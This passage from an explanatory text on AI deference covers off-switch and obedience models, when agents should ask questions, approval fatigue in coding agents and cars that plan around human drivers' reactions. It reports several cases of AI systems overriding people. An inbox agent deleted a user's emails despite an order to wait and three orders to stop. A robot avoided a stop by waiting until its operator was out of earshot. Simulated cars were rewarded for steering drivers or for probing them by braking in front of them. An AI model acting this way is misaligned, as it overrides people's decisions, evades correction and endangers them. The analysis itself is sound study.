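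The problem disappears if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. Agents that defer individually then also defer as a group, however many there are. But a small departure from that sum can be enough to make an agent stop deferring. Suppose an agent expects its action to be worth 0.4, below the limit of 0.5 for σ = 1 and β = 1, and that running both actions adds a bonus of 0.15. If the other agent will act anyway, the first agent's action adds 0.55, so it acts without asking.

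The agents in the advertising example were already close to the limit when they worked alone. By the same formula, if σ were 2 instead of 1, each would prefer to wait even if the other had already launched. Designers who test agents one at a time should therefore check how much each agent gains by deferring, as well as whether it defers. The analysis also assumes that the agents can't communicate and that they decide at the same time.

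### When the operator's orders are wrong

The off-switch game is about permission for one plan. Operators more often give a series of orders, from which an agent can learn what they want and when they have made a mistake. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that receives an order at each step and decides whether to follow it. They define two quantities:

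- Obedience is the probability that the robot does what the operator ordered.
- Autonomy advantage is the average extra reward from what the robot does, compared with what the operator ordered.

A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so a robot can do better than its orders only by sometimes disobeying them. The best robot infers the operator's objective from all the orders so far and picks the action with the highest expected value. Milli and colleagues prove that this robot obeys every order if and only if the operator is perfectly rational.

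If the operator never makes mistakes, the latest order is the best action under every objective that fits the past orders. It is therefore also the best action on average across those objectives, so the robot obeys. If the operator does make mistakes, the robot eventually learns the objective well enough to recognise them, and from then on it follows only the correct orders. With an operator who is right 80% of the time, it would end up obeying 80% of orders. More erratic operators eventually gain more from such a robot, but they wait longer for that gain because their orders are less informative.

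The best possible robot's calculation is often too slow, so Milli and colleagues also consider a simpler robot. It chooses the θ that makes the orders so far most likely (the maximum-likelihood estimate) and acts on that. This robot will follow any first order that would be the best action under at least one θ, because the θ that best explains a single order is one that makes that order the best action. A robot with strong initial beliefs may instead treat the order as a mistake. For example, a robot that starts out nearly certain that its operator wants speed might ignore a first request to go carefully.

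Another advantage of the maximum-likelihood robot is that assuming the wrong β doesn't change what it does. Since β only sets the units of value, a robot that assumes half the true β estimates a θ twice as large, and the best action stays the same. The robot arm with the mug did change its route when β changed, because it had only two fixed objectives to choose between and couldn't rescale them.

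### The missing feature

Assuming the wrong features is more dangerous. Suppose a robot controls a heater with the settings low, medium and high, and it models the operator's value as θ times the heat. High is best if θ is positive and low is best if θ is negative, so medium is never the single best setting. An operator who finds medium comfortable asks for it nine times and, on one cold morning, asks for high. The most likely θ is then slightly positive, so the robot sets the heater to high every time and treats the nine requests for medium as mistakes.

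The model lacks a feature for how far the room is from a comfortable temperature. With that feature included, the robot can explain all the requests for medium and will follow them. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, Milli and colleagues found that robots with missing features were less obedient than they should have been, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient than they needed to be, because they had more ways to explain an order. They still did better than a robot that always obeyed, and their advantage over it eventually reached the maximum. Designers who are unsure whether people care about a feature should therefore probably include it.

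A robot can also check whether its model is missing features. It obeys every order at first, and works out for each one whether it would have obeyed if that order had been the first. If its features are right, it should find that it would have obeyed nearly all the orders. The heater robot would have followed only one of the ten requests, the one for high, so it should conclude that its model is wrong and keep obeying. In the simulations, a robot that used its first ten orders for this check did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

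This solution is neat, but the simulated operators were noisily rational and the researchers had defined the possible features. Real operators also have biases, so an order may make no sense to a robot either because its model lacks a feature or because the operator has made a systematic mistake. The check makes the robot obey in both cases. Milli and colleagues think robots should err towards obedience for now, although they want robots eventually to decide for themselves which orders to follow.

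### Should an agent always accept a stop?

Milli and colleagues compare an owner who takes the wheel because a self-driving car is going too fast in the snow with a child who accidentally switches on manual mode. The car should hand control to the owner but not to the child. A car that obeyed every order would get the second case wrong, while one that inferred intent could get both right.

The case for always accepting a stop is that stopping usually does little harm. Suppose stopping needlessly does 1 unit of harm, and carrying on when the operator was right to object does 100. An agent that is 95% sure the operator is mistaken should still stop, since the expected harm is 5 from carrying on and 0.95 from stopping. An agent that is 99.9% sure should carry on, since the expected harm is then 0.1 from carrying on and about 1 from stopping. But if agents that are 99.9% sure are wrong one time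 in fifty, carrying on actually does 2 units of harm on average and stopping does 0.98. A rule of always stopping protects the operator against this overconfidence, which an agent can't correct by consulting the same faulty beliefs.

The argument is weaker for orders to do something, because a mistaken "delete everything" can do far more damage than a mistaken "stop". But stopping can also be dangerous. A car that stops on a railway crossing is in more danger than one that drives off it first, so "stop" should probably mean reaching the nearest safe state. A rule about stopping also has to specify who can give the order, or the child can stop the car too.

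It is also hard to build a useful agent that accepts being stopped. *The shutdown problem* (2024) says that such an agent should shut down when somebody presses the shutdown button, not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. Its three theorems suggest that agents satisfying some innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence whether anybody presses the button, even when they have to give something up to do so. The points-maximising warehouse robot, which would have obeyed any "stop" it heard, did this when it waited for its operator to walk out of earshot.

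At least one large developer has chosen the fixed rule as its policy. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct that should guide the development of its in-house models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models (Reuters, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*).

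Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its AI models ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. This deliberately gives up some of the advantage of autonomy. Microsoft is asking for feedback on the draft (Woollacott, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, 2026), and had not yet used it in training when it was published. The draft is therefore evidence of what Microsoft wants its models to do, but not of whether training can make them do it.

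### An inbox in February 2026

A rule about stops works only if the stop reaches the part of the system that can act on it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands and use its owner's accounts. Yue asked it to look through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". In the off-switch game, this would be an order to defer every time. The agent began deleting emails anyway.

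Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account and describes a screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes Yue told it "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", and finally "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, including one to throw away every email older than 15 February that wasn't on a list to keep. Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the Mac mini it was running on.

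Yue says the agent lost the instruction when it summarized earlier text. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long task fills this space, the agent replaces older material with a shorter summary, called compaction. Yue had tried the same instruction on a small test inbox, where it worked well, but the real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also attributes this explanation to Yue, and nobody appears to have published logs that would confirm it.

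Even if the explanation is right, it covers only the first failure. Compaction could have removed the order to wait for approval, but it doesn't explain why Yue's three orders to stop had no effect, because those were new messages, sent while the agent was already deleting emails.

OpenClaw's design suggests one possible reason. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* lists fixed phrases that abort a task if the user sends one as a separate message. By default, the software passes any other message to the model at the next break in its work, as guidance on the current task, and the model has to interpret it. By October 2026, the list included all three phrases Yue had used, but it doesn't show which of them worked in February. At the time, other users told Yue that a plain "stop" was built into the software, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the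 inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*.

The incident isn't good evidence that agents resist being stopped in the way off-switch theory predicts, because the agent may never have weighed Yue's orders against its plan, or even read them before issuing its next command. But the user loses emails whether the agent overrules an order to stop or fails to notice it.

Afterwards, the agent saved Yue's instruction as a permanent rule in a file that survives compaction. This should prevent it from forgetting the instruction in the same way, but the model still has to read the rule and follow it. Other users suggested a larger memory, which would only postpone the problem, or a second agent to watch the first. Limiting what the agent can do is more dependable. If the agent had been able to label emails but not delete them, Yue's emails would have been safe even after it forgot the instruction and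 ignored every message.

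## When should the agent ask, and how often?

Summer Yue told the inbox agent to wait for approval before acting. If it had obeyed, it would have stopped at every batch of emails, which in a large inbox means many questions. Questions take up the operator's time, and people who face a long run of them stop reading carefully. An agent therefore needs a way to tell which questions are worth asking. One way, from decision theory, is to estimate the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning something before acting. The agent should ask when that gain outweighs the time and attention the question takes.

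### The asking threshold

A shopping agent has to order ink for an operator who owns two printers, and it guesses that the ink is for the newer one. Call the chance that this guess is wrong p, the cost of a wrong order L, and the cost of a question c. Ordering without asking costs p × L on average. Asking costs only c if the operator always answers correctly, so the agent should ask when

p > c / L

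If a wrong order costs 20 and a question costs 1, the threshold is 5%.

Operators make mistakes too. If they answer wrongly with probability e and the agent acts on the answer, asking costs c + e × L, and the threshold becomes

p > c / L + e

With e = 2%, it rises to 7%.

Higher stakes lower the threshold, but never below e. If a wrong order cost 1,000, the threshold would be 2.1%. An agent with a 1.5% chance of being wrong would then expect to lose 15 by ordering. Asking wouldn't help, because the operator is more likely to be wrong than the agent. The agent would do better to read the model number from the printer, or to buy from a shop that accepts returns.

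### Before the point of no return

The loss from a mistake also depends on when somebody notices it. Swapping the ink might mean a loss of 0.5 while it is still in the online basket and 20 after payment. If the agent has a 20% chance of being wrong, it expects to lose 0.1 by filling the basket and 4 by paying. It should therefore fill the basket without asking, but ask before it pays.

Waiting can also make the question unnecessary. If there is an even chance that the agent will find an old receipt that answers the question while it compares prices, leaving the question until the end reduces the expected penalty for asking from 1 to 0.5. But if the operator is slow to reply, the agent may then sit idle at the checkout. It is usually best to ask just early enough to get the answer before the step that the agent can't undo. A self-driving car that is unsure about a junction has to ask before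 it enters, since it can't safely wait in the middle.

"Which printer is this for?" is a clarifying question. The answer gives the agent a fact that it can also use when it orders paper. The agent still makes the decision and, like the hotel-booking assistant, can overrule the answer. "Shall I place this order?" hands the decision to the operator, and the agent can't overrule the reply. A "no" stops the order but doesn't tell the agent what to buy instead. Handing over the decision makes more sense when a mistake would be very serious, or when the operator's reasons are too complicated to explain.

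### Does the agent know when it is unsure?

The threshold is only as reliable as the agent's estimate of p. Language models can state how confident they are, but Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, found these statements unreliable during long tasks. Across four models and tasks of up to 50 steps, stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a task, which is often when an agent pays, sends or deletes something.

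A single confidence score also combines two kinds of uncertainty. An agent looking for a shirt may be unsure because the shop sells forty similar ones, or because the user never mentioned a size. It needs to ask only in the second case. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has the model report its confidence in the next action separately from its uncertainty about the request, and ask whenever its uncertainty about the request reaches a set level.

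Matsnev tried this with five models on shopping and household tasks, half of which left out a detail the agent needed. The measure was F1, which falls when an agent misses a vague request or asks about a clear one. On the household tasks, the average F1 was 73% higher than with a single confidence figure. The method needs no extra training, so a designer can use it with a model available only through a company's interface.

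### Many agents, one operator

When a person runs several agents, each question also delays the others, because the person can't answer them all at once. The fixed penalty per question used so far leaves out this delay. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model it in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*. Each agent has a task that lacks one requirement, such as the longest delivery time a buyer will accept. In every period, the agent can search old records for the requirement, work on other parts of the task, or wait. It can also submit a question while doing any of these. The person is available in each period with probability a, and answers at most one question at a time.

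In one of their examples, each period of delay costs 1, as do submitting a question and having the person answer it. A search costs 0.1 and has an even chance of finding the requirement, and a second search would be useless. The person is available half the time. An agent that asks first still searches if the person turns out to be busy, and withdraws the question if the search succeeds. The expected total costs are:

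| The agent's situation | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else to do | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work left | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with other work to do should ask sooner, even though it needs the answer less urgently, because it can do that work while the person replies but not while it searches. Asking sooner raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%, so a manager who judged agents by how rarely they ask would prefer the policy with the higher cost. The result depends on the agent being able to withdraw the question. If it had to stop searching once it asked, asking first would have a cost of 4.00, and the busy agent should search first.

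The person also has to choose which question to answer first, and no ranking that scores each task separately is always right. Wang and colleagues show this with three tasks and a person who is always available. Task A is urgent, but the records probably contain its answer. Task B is less urgent, and its answer is probably not in the records. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is also a task C, which only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first while A's agent searches the records, because that search will probably succeed and leave the person free for C.

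Exact planning becomes impractical with more than a few tasks, so Wang and colleagues calculate a price for every pair:

price of sharing = cost of both tasks with one person − cost of each task with its own person

Suppose two agents can only wait for an answer from the same operator, who is available half the time. Each period of delay loses 4 for one agent and 1 for the other. If the more urgent agent is answered first, the other waits two extra periods on average, a loss of 2. This loss is part of c in the asking threshold. An agent that would ask at a 5% chance of error when it has the operator to itself should therefore not ask at 5% when others are waiting.

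Across 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, this method cost on average 0.07% more than the best possible plan. It cost 18% to 31% less than three simple rules, such as always asking, or searching once and then asking. Much of that advantage comes from planning each task properly, since a version that ignored the price of sharing cost only about 1% more than the full method in these small cases. With 48 tasks, the full method saved 12%.

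In another experiment, language-model agents chose suppliers while a scripted person answered their questions. When the person was rarely available and searches were expensive, the full method saved 11% compared with the version that ignored the price of sharing, though the experiment used only ten sets of tasks and the savings varied widely among them. The full method saved nothing when searches were just as expensive but the person was always available. The model assumes that every answer is correct, that the agents know how likely a search is to succeed and how often the person is available, and that tasks don't all run into the same problem.

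### Dark signals in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, hundreds of robotaxis ran into the same problem when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed and wait for the answer.

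The first traffic signals failed around noon, and for some hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions for answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted two minutes or more and fell into the regulator's category for vehicles that can't proceed without outside help. Waymo says that some of these stops had causes other than dark signals, such as heavy traffic or erratic drivers, but it doesn't give a breakdown. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it.

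In February 2026, Waymo reported having about 70 remote assistants for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That can be plenty on an ordinary day. Suppose, with invented rates, that each answer takes half a minute, so 70 assistants can give 140 answers a minute. If each car asks once an hour, 50 requests arrive every minute and hardly any car has to wait. Now suppose that 800 of the cars also have a question about a dark traffic signal after every five minutes of driving. At first, that adds 160 requests a minute, for a total of 210, which is more than the assistants can answer. The queue grows until each car waits about four minutes, and it stops growing only because waiting cars don't reach any more dark signals. If assistants answer in order of arrival, a car with an unrelated question on the other side of the city also waits four minutes.

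Raising the asking threshold would shorten the queue, but a car that wrongly enters a junction could kill somebody. It is safer to make the questions unnecessary. Hundreds of cars were asking about the same power cut, so a single report of it could have given them much of the information they needed. Waymo says it can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives its cars that context and reduces their requests. It has also added an alert for sudden rises in questions about dead signals, so that staff can respond sooner. A designer who plans staffing from the average number of questions will miss the risk that the most important ones arrive together.

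### A budget for interruptions

A simpler way to protect people's attention is to limit the number of questions. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, allowed eight language models to ask at most one, two or three questions per task. The models worked as shop assistants and as customer-service agents for a retailer, an airline and a telecoms company. Simulated customers began with a vague request and gave details only when asked.

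Counting questions treats a useful one and a pointless one alike, so the researchers also calculated an attention cost:

cost of a question = 1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

A language model scores each question out of 20 for how easy it is to read and out of 10 for how worthwhile it is, and the question's attention cost depends on both scores. If a customer has only one order, "Which order do you mean?" might score 18 for readability and 1 for value, giving an attention cost of 2.0. An equally clear question about a size that only the customer knows might score 9 for value, giving an attention cost of 1.2. Two annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, they found the conversation with the higher attention cost more tiring 75% of the time.

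| Questions allowed | Cut in attention cost | Task score lost (out of 100) | Share of the gain from asking that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

Agents with a question budget kept 86% to 94% of the score they earned with unlimited questions. That range overstates how well budgets work, because agents that asked nothing already earned much of that score. With a budget of one question, agents lost about half of the improvement that came from asking. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how much the customer minds being interrupted. Going from a budget of three to unlimited questions added only about 1.8 points for each extra unit of attention, roughly half the average return.

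Zhang and colleagues tested a type of asking threshold that compared each question's estimated value with the human attention it would take. It did not reduce the total attention the agents used, and they gained less from each unit of attention than they did with no rule at all. In principle, a threshold should work better than a fixed limit, because it allows many questions about a difficult task and none about an easy one. The researchers tested only one version, so a better one might do well, but the result fits the evidence that agents estimate their own uncertainty badly. A fixed limit doesn't depend on those estimates. Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the attention they used by only 16%.

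The models also differed greatly in how much their questions helped. On the telecoms tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Checking each proposed question against a record of the customer's earlier answers reduced the demand on their attention by a further 13% under the same budget, with little loss of score.

An agent can also ask too little. In the shopping tasks, the customer's opening request left out about seven requirements, and agents discovered only 31% of them even with no limit on questions. The effect of asking also depends on how the simulated customers behave. With a budget of one question, the checking method raised GPT-6-Astra's score by 11.7 points when customers disclosed only what it asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points when they followed the benchmarks' original instructions. Nobody yet knows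 which behaviour is closer to that of real customers.

### Questions that pay off for days

A household robot can use an answer many times, whereas a customer-service agent may never meet the same person again. Suppose the robot is unsure whether its operator wants tea or coffee at four o'clock, and would make the same mistake every day for ten days if it didn't ask. One reliable answer prevents ten mistakes, so with the original figures the threshold for asking falls from 5% to 0.5%. The robot should ask most often in its first days and whenever the routine or the household changes.

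*PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied such a robot in five simulated homes with ten simulated people. Every simulated hour from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., the robot watched what the person was doing, checked its record of earlier days, and decided whether to help at once or ask first. It could ask about the person's overall intention or the specific help they needed.

Robots that could ask generally helped more accurately than robots that had to guess, but the ones that asked most were not the most efficient. A language model that followed a few worked examples to decide when to ask was accurate but asked more often than any other version. Robots trained to decide when to ask were also accurate and asked fewer questions. They often asked while uncertain and relied more on their records once these became informative.

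To compare the robots, He and colleagues used a score called clarification utility:

U = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

This score penalises questions heavily. A robot that never asks and is right 60% of the time scores 0.6, and so does one that asks at every other step and is right 90% of the time. If a mistake counts as a loss of 20 and a question as a loss of 1, the first robot's average loss is 8 per step and the second's is only 2.5. More generally, an extra question raises the score only if it adds more than U correct actions. At U = 0.6, it would have to raise the chance of being right by more than 60 percentage points, unless the answer also helped later. The score may suit a robot that fetches cups, but it would discourage a robot that hands out medicine from asking sensible questions.

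### What a question does to the person who answers

All these calculations assume that a question has no effect on the operator beyond getting an answer. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 180 people. Each person used an AI assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. The assistant gave each participant one correct recommendation and two that broke a requirement shown on the screen.

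| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the assistant could match people's preferences when it asked questions and picked an option at random when it didn't. But people who had answered questions also accepted more faulty recommendations. They felt better understood and more satisfied, although their general trust in the assistant did not change.

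The effect was strongest when the mistake was closely related to something the assistant had asked about. For example, the assistant asked whether the person wanted to install the lock themselves. A faulty answer could respect that preference but propose a two-week wait when the deadline was one week. People accepted 60% of answers with this kind of mistake, compared with 43% when the mistake concerned a part of the decision the assistant had not asked about.

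This doesn't mean an assistant should stop asking. The researchers fixed the number of faulty answers, while in real use a good question should prevent some of them. If people accept 52% of faulty answers when the assistant has asked questions and 39% otherwise, the questions have to prevent more than a quarter of the faults to reduce the number that people accept. The acceptance rates may also differ when faults are rare. An agent that has asked about one part of a task could point out which other requirements it hasn't checked.

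### What is a "yes" worth?

Approval prompts, which ask permission for a single action, are the most common kind of question in many coding agents. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 21 deployed agent systems and found that 15 use approval prompts. According to the paper, one request to reorganise a program's login code can produce dozens of them.

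Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of approval prompts. The company attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the rate at 97%. Neither figure proves that people are careless, since nearly all the commands may have been fine. Testing this would require showing people a dangerous command and seeing whether they refuse it.

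In a test commissioned by Anthropic, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding session and replaced one approval prompt partway through with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing most of its prompts with an automated check. Even so, the decline over a session is what we would expect from approval fatigue.

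An agent can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a "yes" should raise its confidence that a command is safe. Suppose 1% of proposed commands are dangerous and people approve 99% of the safe ones.

| Share of dangerous commands that the person refuses | Chance of danger after a "yes" | How costly a mistake must be to justify a prompt that costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10% | 111 |
| 13.6% | 0.87% | 735 |
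| 5% | 0.96% | 2,000 |

The last column divides the cost of the prompt by the chance that it stops a dangerous command, and ignores safe commands that the person refuses by mistake. With a careful reviewer, a "yes" lowers the chance that the command is dangerous to a tenth of what it was. After fifty prompts, a "yes" still gives permission, but it barely changes the agent's belief, so the agent shouldn't treat it as proof that the command is safe.

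Each unnecessary prompt may therefore make later ones less useful, which the basic asking threshold doesn't take into account. An agent that asks before reading a file leaves the user less attentive when it later asks to delete a database. Grouping small decisions into one plan may help. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people review plans more closely, although plans may also give them more to disagree with.

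### How programmers supervise a coding agent

As people gain experience with an agent, they tend to let it run without manual approval more often, but they also interrupt it more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Users with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop), while more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

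Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is consistent with how much attention approval prompts require, since users must respond to every prompt but need to interrupt only when they object to something. But the shift makes silence harder to interpret, because the agent no longer gets an approval for each action and can't tell whether a quiet user is watching.

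On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Some of those interruptions may have provided information that the agent should have asked for.

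Claude Code asked more often on difficult tasks, as the threshold recommends, but that doesn't show it asked at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that some of Claude Code's questions may have been unnecessary, and that product features such as a planning mode may have affected how often it stopped. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder work. New users start with manual approval switched on, so part of the shift may be people changing that setting. People who reach 750 sessions probably also differ from those who give up after ten.

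The data come from one company's product, used mostly for software work, between late 2025 and early 2026. A language model classified the tasks and the reasons for stopping. Programmers can often test an agent's work before they release it, which makes it easier to let the agent work while they watch. In law or medicine, checking the result may take as much expertise as producing it, and Anthropic expects that users in those fields may change their habits more slowly or differently.

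## Should the agent plan around how people will react?

Unlike Claude Code, which can stop and wait for a programmer's answer, a self-driving car merging into heavy traffic can't ask the driver in the next lane for permission, so it has to predict what that driver will do. The driver's behaviour also depends on what the car does first. The driver isn't the car's operator and may have the opposite goal to the car's, but their response still determines which of the car's plans will work.

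### The driver's best reply

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, have the car plan in two steps. For each plan a that it could carry out, it predicts the reply h that would be best for the driver. It then picks the plan that works out best for the car once the driver has replied:

B(a) = the reply h with the highest V_driver(a, h)

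chosen plan = the plan a with the highest V_car(a, B(a))

This is a nested optimisation, because the car has to solve the driver's problem as part of solving its own. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds.

In an invented example, the car can merge ahead of the driver or wait and merge behind. The driver can brake or keep going.

| | Driver brakes | Driver keeps going |
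|---|---|---|
| Car merges ahead | Car +3, driver −1 | Car −100, driver −100 |
| Car merges behind | Car 0, driver −1 | Car 0, driver 0 |

If the car merges ahead, the driver's best reply is to brake, since losing 1 is better than losing 100. If the car merges behind, the driver's best reply is to keep going. The car gets 3 from merging ahead and 0 from merging behind, so it merges ahead.

Self-driving cars have traditionally treated other drivers as moving obstacles. The car predicts where a driver is heading and plans to stay out of the way. In the example, it would assume that the driver will keep going whatever the car does, so merging ahead would seem to cost 100 and the car would wait. According to *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017), this approach can leave cars unable to merge onto a highway or stuck at a four-way stop.

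An agent can also use predictions of what people will do to adapt to them. Dragan describes an experiment in which 234 online participants worked on route-planning puzzles with a robot. Teams finished significantly faster when the robot revised the joint plan after each of the person's moves than when it stuck to its original plan. A robot that also predicted the person's next target did better still.

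The two-step method assumes that the driver takes the car's plan as fixed and doesn't try to influence it. Dragan gives three reasons for not modelling the full game between driver and car: it takes too long to solve, it can have several solutions with no way to tell which one the driver has in mind, and people don't reason like this in everyday tasks. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, accepts that the simpler model would not work well with adversarial people.

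Real plans involve continuous steering and acceleration, so the car can't list them all in a table. It improves its plan in small steps, and for each step it needs to know how the driver's best reply would shift. At the best reply, a tiny change in the driver's speed v makes no difference to the driver's value V, so ∂V/∂v = 0. This has to remain true when the car moves a further distance x into the lane, which gives

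dv/dx = −(∂²V/∂v∂x) / (∂²V/∂v²)

Suppose V = −(v − 30)² − 4xv, so the driver prefers 30 metres per second on an empty road and slows down as the car moves in. The formula gives −(−4)/(−2) = −2, so each extra metre the car moves in slows the driver by 2 metres per second. Sadigh's car estimated V from recordings of people driving in a simulator. It planned a short way ahead, carried out the first step and then planned again.

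### Ten drivers in a simulator

Sadigh tested the method on ten licensed drivers, who used a steering wheel and pedals in a simple two-dimensional simulator. In the control condition, the autonomous car received a reward for driving fast and avoiding collisions. In the other, it also received a reward for affecting the driver in a particular way.

| Effect that earned a reward | What the car did | How drivers responded, compared with the control |
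|---|---|---|
| The driver slows down | Merged in front of the driver | Drove more slowly (p < 0.0001) |
| The driver moves left, or right | Blocked two lanes and left a third free | Moved further left (p < 0.0001) or right (p < 0.001) |
| The driver crosses a junction first | Backed up slightly | Crossed first more often (p < 0.0001) |

The car backed up because the optimisation found that reversing made it safer for the driver to go, which made going the driver's best response. Nobody had programmed the car to reverse as a signal.

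Real drivers changed their behaviour in the intended direction, though less neatly than the model predicted. The experiment shows that a car can influence drivers when it is rewarded for doing so. It doesn't show that planning around reactions improves an ordinary journey, because both the reward and the behaviour differed between the two conditions. However, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) reports that a car using this method was more efficient than one that treated the driver as a moving obstacle.

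### A nudge to see who is paying attention

In the merging example, merging ahead is worthwhile only if the driver is almost certain to brake. If the driver fails to react with probability q, the expected value of merging ahead is 3 × (1 − q) − 100 × q, which is above zero only when q is below about 2.9%. If attentive drivers always brake for a merging car and distracted drivers never do, a car that estimates a 10% chance that the driver is distracted should wait.

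The car could also edge towards the lane and watch whether the driver slows down. Suppose 95% of attentive drivers would slow down, and 5% of distracted ones. If the driver slows, the chance that they are distracted falls to 0.6% and the car can merge. If they don't, the chance rises to 68% and the car should move back. On average, edging over is worth about 2.1 to the car, before counting any danger or annoyance it causes.

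Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, build such probing into the car's reward:

reward = H(belief before) − H(belief after) + λ × progress towards the car's goal

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the car is sure, and λ sets the weight of the goal term, which covers the driving itself and penalises collisions. In the example, the nudge reduces the car's uncertainty about the driver from 0.47 bits to an average of 0.17. This reward differs from the value of information, which counts only knowledge that could improve a decision. The entropy terms would reward a car for finding out whether a neighbouring driver is distracted even if the car is staying in its own lane and has no use for the information.

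The researchers tested the method on eight drivers aged 21 to 26, who either paid attention to the road or played a game on a phone. The car nudged into the driver's lane, braked in front of the driver or inched into a junction. It estimated whether drivers were paying attention significantly more accurately than a car that only observed them. When it estimated that a driver was distracted, it returned to its own lane, braked less or backed up to make room.

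Braking in front of a driver to find out whether they are looking at a phone can be alarming. Sadigh and colleagues did not test whether people would accept being probed in this way, and they note that a defensive driver might become more aggressive in response. They also model a driver's attentiveness as constant throughout the encounter.

A car that only watches a driver can misjudge them, because its own driving may be causing the behaviour it sees. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) simulated a driver who wanted to travel at 25 metres per second but was behind an autonomous car that started at 20. After 50 seconds, a car that only watched estimated the driver's preferred speed at 19.86, while a car that alternated between watching and probing estimated it at 23.56. The watching car had mistaken the effect of its own driving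 for the driver's preference, much as the warehouse robot mistook the silence caused by its pump for consent. The probing car then used its estimate to identify fast drivers, and slowed down in front of them until they changed lanes.

### How accurate does the prediction have to be?

In *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, Markkula and Dogar (2022) argue that a human model needs to be most accurate where the success of the interaction depends most on what people do. In the merging example, it hardly matters whether drivers brake gently or a little harder. But merging ahead is worth about 2.0 if 1% of drivers fail to brake, and −1.1 if 4% fail. An agent can therefore choose the wrong plan even if its model predicts nearly every driver correctly.

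Markkula and Dogar suggest finding the sensitive points by asking how far one could simplify people's behaviour before the outcome of the interaction changed. Simple rules about speed and distance may be enough for following another car in a single lane, if they include occasional late reactions. A car that relies on a model in which drivers always react in time won't be defensive enough. Merging probably also requires a model of how drivers signal and how they make room for others under local norms.

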